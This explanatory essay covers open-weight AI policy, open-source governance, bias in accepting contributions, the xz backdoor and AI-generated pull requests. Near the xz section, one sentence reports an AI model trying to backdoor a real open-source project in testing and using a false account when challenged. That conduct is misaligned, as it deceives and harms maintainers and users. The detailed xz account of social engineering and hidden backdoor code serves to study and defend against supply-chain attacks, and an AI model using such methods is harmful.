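A US ban on publishing weights above a certain level of capability would apply to American developers such as Amazon, and to Hugging Face and the cloud companies if it covered hosting, but not to Moonshot or Z.ai in China. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is almost three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ban would therefore remove the weaker model and leave the stronger one available to most of the world.

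Existing copies would also survive a ban. The government could forbid Americans to use them, and most companies would obey, but criminals would have little reason to. Defenders who followed the law could lose the fallback that Hugging Face used in July. Researchers would lose the chance to examine the internal states of the most capable open models, though a ban with a high threshold would not cover smaller ones such as Olmicro.

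Just Security objects that if American developers stopped publishing open models, the governments, universities and start-ups that rely on them would turn to Chinese ones. The United States would lose influence abroad without removing the danger.

These objections are strongest against a ban by one country, and supporters of a wider ban have a better case. They can argue that a ban would be worthwhile even if it didn't reach old copies, as long as it stopped the release of the first model that could really help an amateur cause a pandemic. No country could recall that model after its release. Very few organisations can afford to train such a model, so inspectors would have few places to watch. A common rule would also address the problem that each developer can truthfully say it adds little to the danger.

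Opponents can reply that the rule would fail if even one capable developer stayed outside it, while everyone else would still bear its full burden. A ban would also leave the best AI permanently in the hands of a few companies and the governments that license them. People who fear a concentration of power more than a biological attack have good reason to oppose the ban, especially while the evidence that open models help people make biological weapons is so weak.

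On the present evidence, a ban by the United States alone looks like a poor choice, because it would have large drawbacks and prevent little harm. An agreement with China would be much more effective, since the leading open models come from those two countries. It wouldn't have to forbid open weights in general. Both governments could require developers to test a copy deliberately made more dangerous before releasing a model, and block only the models that fail. They would first have to agree on what counts as failing. That is feasible for hacking but much harder for biology, because researchers still lack good measurements of how much a model would help an attacker. The two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026 but have not announced any limit on publishing weights.

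## How does a contributor earn authority in an open-source project?

A government can impose a safety rule on Moonshot or Amazon because each company decides what it publishes. Much of the software that AI systems depend on has no such owner. Volunteers and employees of rival companies write it together, and they need a way to decide which changes to accept, when a new version is ready and whom to trust with the code. Many projects rely on a merit system, a set of rules or customs that gives people authority based on their past contributions.

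One of the oldest and most detailed merit systems belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit that has provided a legal home for community-built software since 1999. Its *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026) counts 302 projects and 10,225 committers, the people who can change a project's code directly.

The system grew out of the Apache web server, which had no single founder. A group of users exchanged fixes by email, and when a newcomer had sent enough good ones, the group gave that person direct access to the code. The foundation says this caused little friction because newcomers were offering to help and nobody was competing for money or a limited number of posts.

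### From contributor to foundation member

Anyone can become a contributor without permission by reporting a bug, sending a fix, improving the documentation or answering other users' questions. But contributors depend on somebody else to accept their work.

After signing an agreement about the rights to their contributions, a committer can merge their own changes to the code. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *The ASF contributor ladder*, some projects let committers make a change before anyone reviews it, while others require the review first. A project can also mix the two, for example by requiring prior review for code but not for documentation.

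The project management committee controls the project. Its members vote on releases, plan future features and choose new committers and committee members. They can reject a change that a committer has already made. They must also check that each release meets the foundation's legal rules. Some projects put every new committer on the committee immediately, and others make them wait.

The foundation's board appoints one committee member as chair, mainly to report to the board. Drost-Fromm and Tompkins (2021), in *Open Source Community Governance the Apache Way*, write that some chairs gained so much standing that colleagues treated them as the project's ruler. Many projects now change chairs regularly, often once a year.

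Foundation members look after the organisation as a whole. The 1,188 members elect the board's nine directors every year. They also nominate new members and elect them by secret ballot. A foundation member can read every project's private mailing lists but has no special say in any project's technical decisions. The Apache Software Foundation's *Members* adds that asking to be elected is frowned on in the foundation's culture. At least two people who had never been committers became members in recognition of their mentoring and organisational work.

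The board can close down a project's committee, but it leaves technical decisions to the committee for as long as it exists.

### Who votes and who can block

Any member of a project's committee can nominate a contributor as a committer. The committee discusses the candidate on a private mailing list so people can be frank, then votes for a week. The candidate needs at least three votes in favour and no veto. The Apache Software Foundation's *Adding committers* suggests looking at how candidates respond to criticism, whether they help with dull tasks, and whether their fixes need only a quick review. The invitation is also private, so the candidate can decline without embarrassment. Committees normally choose their own new members the same way.

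Apache developers write a vote in favour as +1 and a vote against as −1. They sometimes use fractions in informal discussion. A vote of −0.9, for example, means someone strongly dislikes a proposal but won't stand in its way.

Under the Apache Software Foundation's voting rules, a code change put to a committee vote needs three votes in favour and none against. A single vote against (−1) is a veto, and nobody can override it. The objector must give a technical reason, such as a security hole or a loss of speed, or the veto doesn't count. After a valid veto, the proposer can revise the change, withdraw it or persuade the objector to withdraw the veto. The rule protects a project from a majority that has overlooked a serious fault, but it also lets one stubborn person with a plausible reason block a change indefinitely.

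A release needs at least three votes in favour from committee members, and more votes in favour than against. Nobody can veto it, so a release with four votes for and three against can go ahead. A code change can be blocked by one justified vote against it, even if six people vote for it. This difference makes sense because blocking a change leaves the program as it was, but blocking a release could keep urgent security fixes from all the program's users.

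The Apache Software Foundation's *Release Policy* requires committee members to download the code, check its digital signatures, build the program and test it on their own machines before voting in favour of a release. Voting normally stays open for at least 72 hours so that volunteers in every time zone can take part. A committee can shorten this in an emergency, such as an easily exploited security flaw, but must explain why.

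Most routine changes never reach a formal vote. A developer might announce a fix and say she will add it in three days unless somebody objects. Apache developers call this "lazy consensus", and silence counts as agreement. This saves a lot of time, although silence can mean that nobody read the message. A project that requires review before every code change can't use lazy consensus for code.

| Decision | Whose votes count | What it needs | Can one person block it? |
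|---|---|---|---|
| Code change by lazy consensus | Nobody has to vote | No objection within the stated time | Yes, a committee member with a technical reason |
| Code change put to a vote | Usually the project's committee | Three votes for, none against | Yes, with a technical reason |
| New committer or committee member | The project's committee | Three votes for, no veto | Yes |
| Release | The project's committee | Three votes for, and more for than against | No |
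| New foundation member | Foundation members | More votes for than against | No |

Projects can add their own rules. For instance, the bylaws of one Apache Software Foundation project require a two-thirds majority for basic decisions such as adopting a new codebase.

### Why merit belongs to people and not their employers

Under the Apache Software Foundation's stated principles, merit belongs to the individual, regardless of employer, and companies have no votes of their own. A committer who leaves one company for a competitor keeps her access to the code, and her old employer can't appoint a replacement.

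This lets competitors share a project. A company has little reason to improve software that a rival controls, and its engineers might reasonably suspect that the rival would reject their work. The Apache Software Foundation therefore warns that its board may look more closely at a committee that one company's employees dominate.

The rule also protects a project from losing all its developers at once. If they all work for one company, a change in its business strategy can take them all away. Drost-Fromm and Tompkins say that several projects got into trouble when their only major sponsor withdrew.

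Companies can't buy votes in Apache Software Foundation projects, but they still have a lot of influence because they can pay employees to do the work that earns a vote. The foundation pays nobody to write code for its projects, so many committers do it on a company salary. In the foundation's *Success at Apache*, a Tomcat committer who worked unpaid for his first five years says that paid contributors must still put the community's interests before their employer's. That rule is sensible but hard to enforce, since an engineer may favour what her employer needs without being told to.

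Donations don't bring votes either. Anthropic gave the foundation $1.5 million to help start a programme for the open-source software behind AI, but McGrail, a foundation officer, notes in *Success at Apache* that nobody can buy a seat on the foundation's board.

Merit also stays within the project where a person earned it, so a respected Tomcat developer who joins another project starts again as a contributor. Within a project, merit doesn't expire. This helps volunteers who take a year off to raise a child, but it also lets someone keep a veto over code they no longer know well.

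### An invented contributor

Suppose an Apache project removes duplicate documents from large collections of text, as AI developers do before they train a model. Ines, who uses it at a publishing company, notices in January that it deletes some Portuguese poems that aren't duplicates. She reports the bug with two short poems that reproduce it. The committers don't know her, but they can see that she tracked the fault down before asking for help.

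In February Ines sends a fix. A reviewer replies that it makes the program a fifth slower. Many first-time contributors argue or disappear at this point, but Ines rewrites the fix and adds a test. The reviewer now knows how she takes criticism as well as how she writes code.

Over the spring, three users ask the same question on the mailing list. Ines answers them, then rewrites the confusing documentation page that caused it. Her employer gains nothing from this, so others start to see her as someone who cares about the project. She also reviews a few old pull requests that nobody had reviewed.

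In July the committee prepares a release. Anyone can test it and vote, but only committee members' votes are binding. Ines finds that the program crashes on one operating system and votes −1, marking her vote as non-binding. Two committee members reproduce the crash and cancel the release. She has shown that she can find a problem they had missed and explain it clearly enough for them to act on.

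A committee member nominates Ines in September. One colleague points out that all her code is in one part of the program, and another replies that her reviews cover the rest. Five members vote for her and nobody objects. She accepts and gets write access to the code.

Her next test is how she uses that authority. In October she merges a change that stops the program from working, undoes it within the hour and tells the mailing list what went wrong. The mistake does little harm because the project keeps every earlier version of its code. The following spring she joins a cloud company, which wants the program to work best with its own storage service. She tells the list who employs her now and proposes a design that works with any company's storage. A year of bug fixes could not have shown her colleagues how she would handle a mistake or a conflict of interest.

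That autumn the committee votes her in as a member. She can now stop a code change by voting −1, her votes on releases count, and she can nominate the next contributor.

Real projects vary a lot in how quickly contributors become committers. Apache Teaclave's *becoming a member* suggests that about a month of solid activity, or three months of light activity, is typical. Every three months, Apache Doris reviews candidates and nominates the three non-committers with the most commits (recorded code changes). Its committee members can recommend others but must give reasons. Ines might have waited longer at Doris, because answering questions and reviewing code don't add to her commit count.

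The Apache Software Foundation's *Becoming a committer* warns that a contributor can follow all its advice for years without being invited, because the decision belongs to committee members, who have their own reasons.

### Linux, Python and Debian

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, is run by a hierarchy of maintainers instead of committees. Contributors use a file called MAINTAINERS to find where to send a change to any part of the code. The maintainer of that part reviews the change and, if she accepts it, passes it up to a more senior maintainer. Linus Torvalds, who started the kernel in 1991, is at the top and merges the results into the official version.

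The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes a new release every two or three months, typically with about 13,000 sets of changes. That is roughly 140 to 220 a day, far more than Torvalds could review himself, so he has to rely on maintainers whose judgement he has come to trust. Contributors earn responsibility for part of the kernel through merit. Nobody elects maintainers, and a contributor who disagrees with one can only try to persuade that maintainer or someone higher up. Drost-Fromm and Tompkins observe that Linux long depended on one person, but several people now share responsibility for its major parts.

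Python, the programming language used for much AI software, adopted an elected steering council after its founder gave up the final say in 2018. To vote for the council, contributors have to become core developers, who can change the language's main code. Under Python's governance rules, known as PEP 13, a candidate for core developer needs two-thirds of the votes of existing core developers, and the council can still veto the result. The core developers elect a new five-member council after each major release, now about once a year.

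Python's council decides on proposed changes to the language, though it often delegates the decision to an expert. No more than two of its members may have the same employer. Core developers can dismiss the council by a two-thirds vote, but they can lose their own vote if they do nothing significant for two years. Contributors to Python can therefore earn, through merit, some control over the code and a vote for the council, which settles the hardest questions.

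Debian is an operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of separate programs, under a constitution that dates from 1998. To become full developers, applicants must show that they understand the project's principles and, if they will handle software, that they have the technical skill. Developers can then make most decisions about their own work and vote in the annual election for project leader.

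The leader represents Debian, appoints people to particular jobs and decides matters that nobody else is responsible for. But the leader can't order a volunteer to do anything, because the constitution doesn't require anyone to work. A technical committee settles disputes and can overrule a developer by a three-to-one majority. The developers together can reverse the leader's decisions by a simple majority and the committee's by two to one.

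The four systems would treat the same dispute differently. Suppose ten experienced developers want a change and one objects for a sound technical reason. In an Apache project, the objector can block it if she is on the committee. In Linux, the responsible maintainer decides, subject to Torvalds, who has the final say. Python's council can decide either way. In Debian, the program's maintainer decides unless the technical committee overrules them.

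All four give votes or authority only to people who have already contributed to the project. Ordinary users have no vote, even if the software affects them more than it affects the people who write it. McGrail says openly that "the Apache Software Foundation is not a democracy."

### What the system is meant to achieve

A merit system should train people, test their judgement over a long period, and give control to those who do the work. A company can do some of this through interviews and a probation period, but the maintainers of an open project often know nothing about a newcomer except what that person has done in public.

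Training new contributors takes deliberate effort. Drost-Fromm and Tompkins advise maintainers to leave some easy bugs unfixed for beginners to practise on. This slows the project at first, but it gives the maintainers people who can share the work later. Otherwise, they say, the founder answers every question until he burns out. Leaving a bug for beginners would be reckless if it were a security flaw that attackers could exploit within hours.

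The *Adding committers* guide recommends promoting people early, because a mistake in the code is easy to reverse, whereas a good contributor who waits too long may leave permanently. It claims that setting the bar too high has killed many projects. The argument is persuasive for honest mistakes that somebody notices, but weaker if a contributor hides a flaw on purpose or the committee overlooks good people for bad reasons. It also stops working once a faulty version reaches users, because the project can correct only its own copy, which is a good reason for the stricter rules on testing releases.

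The evidence that the system works comes mostly from people inside the foundation. Its web server, Tomcat and other projects have lasted for decades through many changes of staff, which is impressive, but people tend to remember the projects that last. The foundation archived seven inactive projects in fiscal 2026. A merit system also needs interesting work through which to find new maintainers. Drost-Fromm and Tompkins write that a mature program needs fewer changes, so newcomers have less reason to join and fewer chances to prove themselves.

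### How many projects write their rules down

Few projects explain their rules as fully as Apache, Python or Debian. *Governance in Practice* (Oliveira, Conte and colleagues, 2026) searched 8,000 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for files with "governance" in their names. It found them in 72 projects, or 0.9%, and only 54 of those had usable content.

This search missed rules in other places. Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Governance*, read the documentation of 25 of GitHub's most popular projects, including their websites and guides for contributors. None had a dedicated governance file, but 19 explained at least part of how they worked. The researchers looked for four things:

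- how to submit a contribution, if the process differs from the usual one
- who decides whether to accept it, and how (6 of the 25 projects)
- how long a review takes (4 projects)
- how to become a contributor (5 projects)

Only two projects covered all four. The share that covered some of them rose from 32% in an earlier study to 68%, mainly because more projects now describe how to submit work. Most still don't explain who has the authority to approve it.

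A newcomer may learn very little even from a written title. Oliveira and colleagues compared 133 roles and found that projects often used the same word for different jobs, or different words for the same job. A "maintainer" might review code in one project, but might also plan releases, sort bug reports, train newcomers and represent the project in public in another. The largest group of roles they identified, with 50 examples, was this kind of core maintainer.

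The study describes a "maintainer paradox", in which the people who are supposed to share out authority end up with most of it and most of the work. The study examined projects' documents, not their practices, so some maintainers may delegate more than the documents suggest. But a newcomer like Ines would have to work out a typical project's route to authority by watching who gets promoted, and she might not learn why others were passed over.

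## Does earned trust select the right people?

A merit system can turn away good contributors or promote someone who means harm. Most research on unfair rejection compares outcomes for men and women. The best-documented case of misplaced trust is xz, a widely used program in which an attacker planted a backdoor after contributing useful work for more than two years.

### Whose contributions get accepted

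A pull request is often the first thing a project learns about a newcomer, so bias at this point could affect everything that follows. In *Gender differences and bias in open source*, Terrell and colleagues (2017) studied about three million pull requests that men and women made on GitHub between 2010 and 2015. GitHub doesn't ask for users' gender, so the researchers looked up about four million users' email addresses on the social network Google+, where people had stated their gender, and found matches for 35% of them.

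"Gender differences and bias in open source" found that projects accepted 78.7% of women's pull requests (proposed code changes) and 74.6% of men's, although the researchers had expected a lower rate for women. Women's changes were larger on average, so they hadn't chosen easier work. The researchers think the women who contribute may be more skilled on average than the men, perhaps because less skilled women have already left programming.

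The result was different for outsiders, meaning people with no authority in the project, if their profile showed their gender. Acceptance was 12.0% lower for women with a recognisable name and picture than for women with a neutral profile. Among men, the gap was 3.8%. Prejudice against women can't explain the gap among men, so people who show their names probably differ in other ways from people who don't.

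To allow for such differences, the researchers compared requests that were alike in size and other respects. Among outsiders whose gender was visible, men's acceptance rate was then 1.2% higher than women's, and there was no clear gap when gender was hidden. This is evidence of a small bias. If a woman needs 20 accepted requests to become a committer and projects accept 60% of hers, she has to send about 33. A man with the 1.2% advantage would save less than one request.

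A single unfair rejection can matter more than that if it makes a beginner give up. The study also leaves out people who never sent a request. Only 11.2% of the developers in a 2013 survey of open-source contributors were women, and most of this imbalance seems to arise before anyone reviews women's code.

### The trouble with the word "meritocracy"

Some critics accept that projects should judge people by their work but object when projects announce that they already do so fairly. *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (Castilla and Benard, 2010) tested whether such an announcement makes decisions worse. In the study, 445 people with managerial experience, recruited at a business school, were asked to divide $1,000 in bonuses among three employees of an invented company. Two of them, Michael and Patricia, had the same performance score and equally good comments, while the third had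 a lower score.

Some participants first read company values that promised fair rewards based on performance, and the others read values that did not stress merit.

| Experiment | Company that stresses merit | Comparison company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (229 people) | Michael gets $46 more | Patricia gets $51 more |
| 2 (115 people; the third employee is a woman) | Michael gets $34 more | Patricia gets $47 more |
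| 3 (101 people; new comparison text) | Michael gets $46 more | Patricia gets $2 more |

Castilla and Benard hadn't expected Patricia to do better at the comparison company. They suspected that its values, which gave managers a lot of discretion, had led participants to assume her score was unfairly low and compensate for it. When they removed that discretion in the third experiment, her advantage disappeared. The difference between the two companies shrank from about $98 in the first experiment to $48 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.161).

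People who feel sure of their own fairness may check themselves less, but the experiments didn't test this explanation. The experiments also have limited bearing on open source, where reviewers see the work itself rather than a supervisor's score. The effect was strongest for bonuses, which colleagues rarely see. Giving someone commit access is more like a promotion, and for promotions the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

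Findings on gender bias don't always replicate. Terrell and colleagues expected bias against women partly because of a 2012 experiment in which scientists rated a job application lower when it carried a woman's name. *REVERSAL*, a post by one of the researchers who later repeated the experiment with many more participants, reports bias against men instead.

Castilla does not want employers to give up on merit. WAPPP Wire (2016), a Harvard blog on women and public policy, reports his finding that gender and other personal characteristics stopped affecting bonuses once the people who set them had to account for their decisions. Apache committees do nearly the opposite when they discuss candidates in private, because contributors they pass over are not given reasons they could challenge. A committee could keep its discussions private but publish its criteria and tell candidates what they lack.

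Some organisations have dropped the word "meritocracy". GitHub removed a rug reading "United Meritocracy of GitHub" from its office in 2014, after critics said that it mocked people whom the industry had shut out. Mozilla took the word out of its governance statement in 2018. It continued to give authority to people who show ability through their contributions, but promised to correct biases in the process. Keeping the practice without the word seems right, because calling a project a meritocracy means claiming that it selects the most able people, and few projects have ever measured whether they do.

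### Time as a hidden qualification

Merit systems also reward people who have more time to contribute. A volunteer who gives five hours a week puts in 260 hours a year, which someone paid to work on the project full-time does in six and a half weeks. The paid contributor will send more fixes, answer more questions and be online when a discussion starts. A parent with a second job may go unnoticed despite being the better programmer.

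There are good reasons to choose maintainers by their contributions, even though this favors people who can put in more hours. A full-time developer knows the code better after a year, and the project needs maintainers who will be available in an emergency. Degrees, job titles and personal connections depend on money and background at least as much as contributions do, and anyone can inspect public work. But these reasons don't justify judging people by the number of changes they make. A committee that looks at how well someone handled five difficult changes will be fairer to part-time contributors than one that looks at who made fifty.

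### How an attacker earned the trust of xz

Reviewing work without knowing who did it is an obvious remedy for bias, but the xz attack is a reason to want to know more about contributors.

xz compresses files. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), but a single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, looked after it. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, sets out how he came to share control with an attacker.

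In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless change to the project's mailing list. More followed, and Collin began to merge them. In April 2022, a "Jigar Kumar" complained that Tan's changes were taking too long to be merged. In May, a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained part of the project. Collin apologised for being slow. In June he explained that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and pointed out that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Kumar and Ens kept pressing him to hand the project over to somebody else. Neither person's email address seems to have appeared anywhere else online, so the attacker probably invented them both.

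After months of being helpful and patient, Tan was the obvious person to take over some of the work. By the end of 2022, Tan could merge changes directly. During 2023, Tan published releases, answered users' questions and became a contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs for flaws. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, add that Tan owned the project's new home on GitHub because Tan had set it up.

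In July 2023, Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to test xz without a feature that the backdoor would later depend on. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a program at OSS-Fuzz identified Tan as an xz maintainer and labelled the request ready to merge. Google reasonably lets developers decide how it tests their projects, but this meant that Google was also relying on Collin's trust in Tan.

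On 23 February 2024, Tan added the backdoor to xz inside what looked like sample files for testing, which a reviewer can't read as code. The next day, Tan released a new version and uploaded its package by hand. The package included an altered file that was not in the public code, and this file activated the backdoor when someone built xz for Debian or a similar system. The backdoor let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands on a server without logging in. In March, another apparently invented user urged Debian to adopt the latest version.

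Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, then noticed that remote logins to a test system were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, noting that he was "*not* a security researcher". The backdoor had mostly reached test versions of Linux, and no one is known to have used it.

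Freund could trace the fault because so much of the code was public. But nobody had found it by reading the code, and he might never have looked if the attacker's program had been half a second faster.

### Which rules failed

Tan would have been a model candidate by the standards of Apache's guide for committees, and a committee could have read almost all of Tan's work and still voted yes. Przymus and Durieux found that most of the lines Tan changed were documentation and translations, and that only eight of Tan's commits were malicious. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Tan in several projects.

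A long trial keeps out vandals, who won't spend a year correcting translations. It is much less effective against paid attackers, and could even raise their share among people with commit access. Suppose, using invented figures, that one newcomer in 1,000 is an infiltrator. Honest volunteers change jobs or lose interest, so only 30% of them last long enough to get commit access, while 90% of infiltrators do. About 3 in 1,000 new committers would then be infiltrators, triple their share of newcomers, because the trial selects for persistence.

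The more specific failure at xz was that Collin, tired and under pressure, made the decision alone, and it gave Tan almost unlimited power. The Intercept (2024) notes that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. Collin couldn't simply reverse the damage, because Tan was hiding it and controlled the releases.

After the attack, the Linux Foundation helped publish a list of warning signs, including strangers who persistently pursue a maintainer or ask for maintainer status. The list would have helped Collin recognise Kumar and Ens, but it would have been less useful against Tan, who did the work first and let others ask for maintainer status on his behalf.

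### What would have helped

GitHub already lets projects require a second person's approval before a change is merged. This would have forced Tan to explain the sample files to someone else, but that person might still have missed the problem. Four days after the first malicious release, a change with a tiny deliberate typo disabled one of xz's security features. The records list Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably missed the typo. The second person must also be real and independent of the first. "Hans Jansen", who contributed the feature that the backdoor relied on and later pressed Debian to update, may have been the attacker under another name.

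Apache's rule for releases would have required at least three people to approve Tan's package before it reached users, but they would have found the altered file only by comparing the package with the public code.

Reproducible builds automate part of that comparison. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code gets exactly the same finished program, so outsiders can check whether a download matches its source. Lins and colleagues point out that this check fails if the source package is compromised, as it was with xz. To avoid this, builders would have to start from the public code rather than a package a maintainer assembled by hand. The researchers checked about 61 Debian packages important to internet servers and found only 10 that used a source package generated automatically from the public code.

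If Debian had built xz that way, Tan would have had to put the altered file in public view. This would have made the attack riskier but not impossible, since the sample files were already public and nobody had questioned them. Building this way and requiring a second reviewer is still probably the best protection available, because neither measure depends on judging anyone's character.

Identity checks are meant to judge the person. Debian's package maintainers meet in person and inspect each other's documents before they vouch for a newcomer's digital key. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting on government software also wanted to know who had written the programs they used. But attackers can steal or borrow an identity, and a developer of privacy software may face arrest if her government learns her name. Checks also give reviewers more information that may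 bias them. A project could limit the harm by letting newcomers use neutral names and checking identity only when someone is about to become a maintainer.

Paying Collin would have helped him more directly. Lins and colleagues argue that paid maintainers have more time for reviews, are less likely to hand sensitive jobs to people they barely know, and cost more to bribe. A long-standing contributor did become xz's second maintainer, but only after the attack.

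Some attackers skip the years of work it takes to earn trust and target someone who already has it. *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026) describes how criminals invited a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript package, to a convincing online meeting. He installed what he thought was missing meeting software, and it stole the passwords they needed to publish a malicious version of the package. No method of choosing maintainers would have prevented this, but requiring a second approval for every release might have.

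AI may also make patient attacks easier to carry out. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the AI model spent 34 hours on its attempt and used a false account when someone challenged it.

### Merit as a number

A committee's judgement can be biased, and a single worn-out maintainer's can fail. One alternative is to score contributors with a formula. SourceCred, an open-source tool that several online communities have used to share out money, calculates each contributor's score from the project's records.

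It starts by drawing a graph. Every pull request, bug report, comment and person is a point, and lines connect a pull request to its author, its reviewers and the bug report it answers. Credit then flows along the lines, as in PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. In simplified form:

score of a point = α × its starting share + (1 − α) × credit arriving from connected points

Each point divides the credit it passes on according to the weight of its lines. α is the small fraction of the credit that the system hands out afresh in every round. The program repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. Even a short contribution therefore scores well if other valuable contributions depend on it.

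A small example without loops can be worked by hand. Suppose a release is worth 100 points, split equally among the pull requests it contains. The author of each pull request keeps half its points, and the other half goes to whatever it builds on. If the author names no earlier work, they keep all the points. Ines writes a fix that answers Ravi's bug report, and Tom writes a second fix that builds on hers.

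1. The release gives 50 points to each fix.
2. Tom's fix gives 25 to Tom and 25 to Ines's fix, which now has 75.
3. Ines's fix gives 37.5 to Ines and 37.5 to the bug report, which passes them all to Ravi.

Ravi wrote no code, yet he scores as high as Ines and higher than Tom. The main attraction of the method is that it gives him credit when a simple count of commits would have given him none.

Suppose the project pays $1,000 per release in proportion to the scores. Tom notices that mentioning Ines's fix halves his points, so next time he leaves it out. Then he splits his work into three small pull requests.

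| What Tom does | Ines | Ravi | Tom | Tom's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records his work honestly | 37.5 | 37.5 | 25 | $250 |
| Leaves out the link to Ines's fix | 25 | 25 | 50 | $500 |
| Also splits his fix into three | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 | $750 |

Tom has tripled his pay without doing any more work, and the project's records have become less accurate. The maintainers can weight pull requests by importance, but then somebody must judge importance, which brings back the personal judgement that the formula was meant to replace. If reviewers' ratings set the weights, friends can rate each other highly.

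Even small rewards can attract pointless contributions. In 2020 the cloud company DigitalOcean offered a T-shirt to anyone who made four pull requests in October, and maintainers received a flood of pointless edits. Larger rewards attract automation. The tea protocol pays open-source developers in cryptocurrency according to a score based on which packages depend on which. In November 2025, Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 junk packages published to collect tea tokens, many set up to depend on each other.

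Rewarding contributors with votes is more dangerous than rewarding them with money, because whoever wins the votes can change the scoring formula. Lins and colleagues compare influence earned through contributions to proof of stake, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency get power over its network in proportion to their holdings. Proof of stake is secure only while a majority stake costs too much to buy. In a small open-source project, a determined group can easily outwork one volunteer and make most of the contributions. Tan was xz's main contributor in 2023 and would have scored very highly under a contribution-based system.

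The researchers' opposite example is Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. A handful of people whom the Tor community knows personally run the servers that decide, by majority vote, which machines belong to the network. This system is hard to infiltrate, but it leaves little room for a talented stranger. A score is probably most useful for drawing a committee's attention to someone like Ravi, whom it might otherwise overlook.

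### Competence and the right to decide

A contributor's good fixes are strong evidence that their next fix will work, because the task is similar and colleagues can test the result. They are weak evidence of good intentions, since an attacker also has good reason to send good fixes until they get access. They are even weaker evidence that the contributor should choose values for other people.

That last gap hardly matters for a program like xz, because nearly everyone who compresses a file wants to get it back intact. But a language model has to handle questions on which competent people disagree, such as when to refuse to give medical advice, how to describe a disputed border, or what to tell a teenager who asks about suicide. Making training twice as fast gives an engineer no special claim to settle these questions for millions of users.

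She lacks legitimacy, meaning decision-making authority that the people affected have reason to accept. It can come from their consent or from a fair procedure in which they have a say. Skill doesn't give her this authority, just as training doesn't entitle a pilot to choose where the passengers go.

Defenders of merit systems can argue that volunteers shouldn't have to build something they object to, and that anyone who dislikes the result can use another program or fork this one. That is a good argument when leaving is easy, but a patient whose hospital relies on an open model did not choose it and can't fork it. A project also can't simply leave technical matters to engineers and values to everyone else, because some decisions, such as which texts to filter from the training data, involve both.

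Giving users a vote would still leave a project open to infiltration. Kumar and Ens posed as frustrated users, without claiming to be good programmers, and Ens told Collin that "the community desires more". A project would need to verify that its users are real before counting their votes.

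## What happens to merit when AI writes the contributions?

Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust at xz, but newcomers can now produce work much faster. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes one account that opened 12 pull requests in under three hours at Apache DataFusion, a database query engine he helps maintain. Merit systems judge newcomers mainly by their contributions, so it matters whether contributions still take any effort.

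### What a pull request used to show

Before AI could write code, someone who wanted to fix a bug had to learn how the project worked, find the fault, write the change and test it. Most people gave up along the way. Robles and German (2026) argue in *You can contribute if you* that maintainers could therefore infer from a finished change that it was probably worth reading and that its author cared enough that they might stay. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative because people who aren't serious won't make the effort.

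With AI, a change takes little effort to write, but a maintainer must still work out what it is for, whether it suits the rest of the program and who will look after it later. The contributor's AI can also write the description, the tests and the replies to the reviewer, so the reviewer learns less about the contributor from these too.

Suppose a project gets 20 pull requests a month from newcomers, each takes an hour to review, and two of the newcomers become regular contributors. The project spends ten hours of review for each new regular. Then AI brings 80 more requests a month from people who won't stay, and the maintainers can't tell which ones they are. If the maintainers review everything, they spend 50 hours for each new regular. If they still have only 20 hours and choose requests at random, they gain an average of one regular every two and a half months instead of two a month, even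 though the original newcomers are as keen as before.

### How much low-quality AI work there is

DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. On some days the project's automatic tests took more than seven hours to start. Lamb thinks most of these contributors mean well and just give an agent an instruction like "find and fix bugs in open source projects". Their patches often solve the wrong problem or one that nobody has, though he says people make the same mistakes without AI.

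Maintainers call this sort of work "AI slop". *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop in a title or label. It found 1,786, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed near that level until the study ended.

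Contributors disclosed their use of AI at the start in 13.9% of these requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Maintainers merged 11 of the requests (0.6%) and typically closed the others within about six hours. They gave no reason in 439 cases. The most common reasons given were that the request broke the project's AI policy (141), that the changes made no sense (122) and that the request looked AI-generated (117).

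The low merge rate is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, because maintainers had already judged these requests to be poor. A more informative finding is that the typical flagged request changed only two files, the same number as in a study of pull requests from before AI coding tools, so a maintainer can't recognise slop by its size.

The flagged requests came from just 76 projects, and 42% came from two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python package click. These counts are minimums because the search missed requests that maintainers described in other words or closed without labelling.

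Maintainers' own estimates are much higher. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* (October 2026) reports that 59% of maintainers saw contributions grow. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were slop, and 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* adds that 64% of maintainers of large projects said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. But 71% of all maintainers thought AI had made it easier to contribute.

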